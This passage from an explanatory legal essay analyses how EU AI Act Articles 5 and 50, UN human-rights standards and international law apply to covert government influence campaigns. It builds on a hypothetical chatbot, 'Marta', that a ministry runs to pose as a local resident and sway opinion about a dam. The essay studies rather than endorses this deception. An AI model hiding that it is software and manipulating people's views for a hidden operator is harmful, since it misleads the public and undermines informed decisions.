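The first element is easy to prove because Marta's invented life is deceptive. The second is arguable, since residents who think their neighbours support the dam are deciding on false information. The third is much harder, because persuasion experiments show average shifts in opinion but seldom show which people changed their minds. The fourth may be impossible to prove if the only effect was that some people came to like a dam. A campaign that frightened people away from a safe vaccine would be a far stronger case, because those who believed it could fall ill.

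A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It would be more relevant to an agent that picked out indebted farmers and pressed them to sell their land.

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems but left these two bans in force. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a government could exempt its ministries. No regulator appears to have used Article 5 against a state influence campaign.

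### The duty to disclose a machine

Article 50 requires suppliers of systems that talk to people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The amendment delayed only the separate duty to add machine-readable marks to generated content, and only for systems already on the market, which have until 2 December 2026.

If the ministry had Marta built and put her into service under its own authority, it would probably count as her supplier. The ministry would then break the law if an autonomous Marta told the farmer about her bus journeys without saying she was software, whatever she said about the dam. This breach is far easier to prove than manipulation, because nobody has to measure harm or a change of mind.

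People can weaken the duty by passing on a model's output themselves. If a clerk copies a model's comments into a Facebook account and answers the replies personally, the farmer may not be interacting with an AI system at all. A further rule requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Most of the campaigns that OpenAI exposed had people between the model and the audience.

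The label also doesn't have to identify who runs the chatbot, so "I am an AI assistant" would satisfy Article 50 without revealing the ministry's role. Another EU regulation partly fills this gap by requiring political advertising to name its sponsor. If the ministry paid a firm to run Marta before a referendum, the firm would probably have to name the ministry.

The largest gap concerns the agencies most likely to run covert campaigns. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, including contractors. An energy ministry would struggle to claim this exemption for a campaign about a dam, but an intelligence service could claim it more easily, and a regulator might never see the evidence needed to challenge the claim.

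### International standards

In 2017 the freedom of expression experts of the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights issued a joint declaration on disinformation. Under it, governments should not make, sponsor or spread statements that they know, or reasonably should know, to be false. The word "sponsor" covers contractors, and the standard applies at home and abroad. But the declaration isn't binding, and it concentrates on false statements. A government that used fake accounts posing as neighbours to post only accurate figures might comply, unless the fake identities also count as false statements.

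There is a broader argument in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to hold opinions without interference. Unlike the right to express opinions, this right has no exceptions. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 1996 that voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". Taken literally, that covers Marta even if she tells the truth.

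Nobody has settled how much influence amounts to interference, since every advertisement tries to change opinions. It is also disputed whether a state owes these duties to people in other countries whom it reaches only online. The committee can't enforce its views, and China has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

A government targeted by a foreign campaign may instead rely on the principle of non-intervention, which forbids states to interfere in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion. Blocking the valley's referendum website would be coercive, since residents could not vote as they wished. Persuading them to vote no leaves the choice with them, even if the persuaders lie about who they are.

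Some lawyers reply that deception on a large enough scale takes control of a decision away from the people making it. New Zealand's government accepted part of this argument in 2020, when it suggested in a statement on international law in cyberspace that a prolonged, coordinated disinformation operation could breach the principle if it significantly undermined a country's public health efforts during a pandemic. The American campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines was running at the time. Whether it met that standard depends on its effect, which nobody has measured.

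Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for a contractor's conduct if the contractor acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. As with the dam ministry's forty paid residents, the difficulty is proving who gave the instructions.

### Powers that can be turned on critics

Rules that restrict a government's own messages give it little power over anyone else. Germany's rule has protected the AfD, a party that the ministers concerned opposed. Laws that let officials act against other people's covert campaigns are more dangerous, because officials may decide that their critics are running one. For this reason, the 2017 declaration also called on states to abolish vague bans on "false news".

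Even an advisory body can arouse this fear. In February 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security set up a Disinformation Governance Board to coordinate its work on false and misleading information. It announced the board in April. Under political pressure, it suspended the board three weeks later and abolished it in August, before the board had met. In May 2026 GAO's *Department of Homeland Security—Application of an Appropriations Act Prohibition* (2026) concluded that the department had broken the law by signing the board's charter, because Congress had forbidden it to reassign duties among its officials without permission. GAO ruled four years after a senator had asked it to, and did not decide whether the board threatened free speech.

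Drafters can limit abuse by targeting deception instead of opinions or foreign connections. Georgia's parliament targeted foreign connections in 2024, when it required organisations that received more than 20% of their income from abroad to register as pursuing the interests of a foreign power. A farmers' association with a grant from a foreign river charity could fall under such a law even if it put its name on everything it published.

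Under Britain's National Security Act 2023, foreign interference is a crime only if the person acts for a foreign power, or intends to benefit one, and uses means such as coercion, another crime or a misrepresentation, which can include lying about who they are. They must also intend a listed effect, such as interfering with a political process, or be reckless about causing one. The farmers' association would not be breaking this law, because it hides nothing.

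Article 50 avoids the problem differently. It requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine but not who runs it, so a dissident's chatbot can obey the law without exposing the dissident. Requiring every operator to identify itself would expose the ministry behind Marta, but it would also give the ministry a list of its critics. A narrower rule could require only public bodies and their contractors to identify themselves, as GAO's test already does for American agencies addressing Americans.
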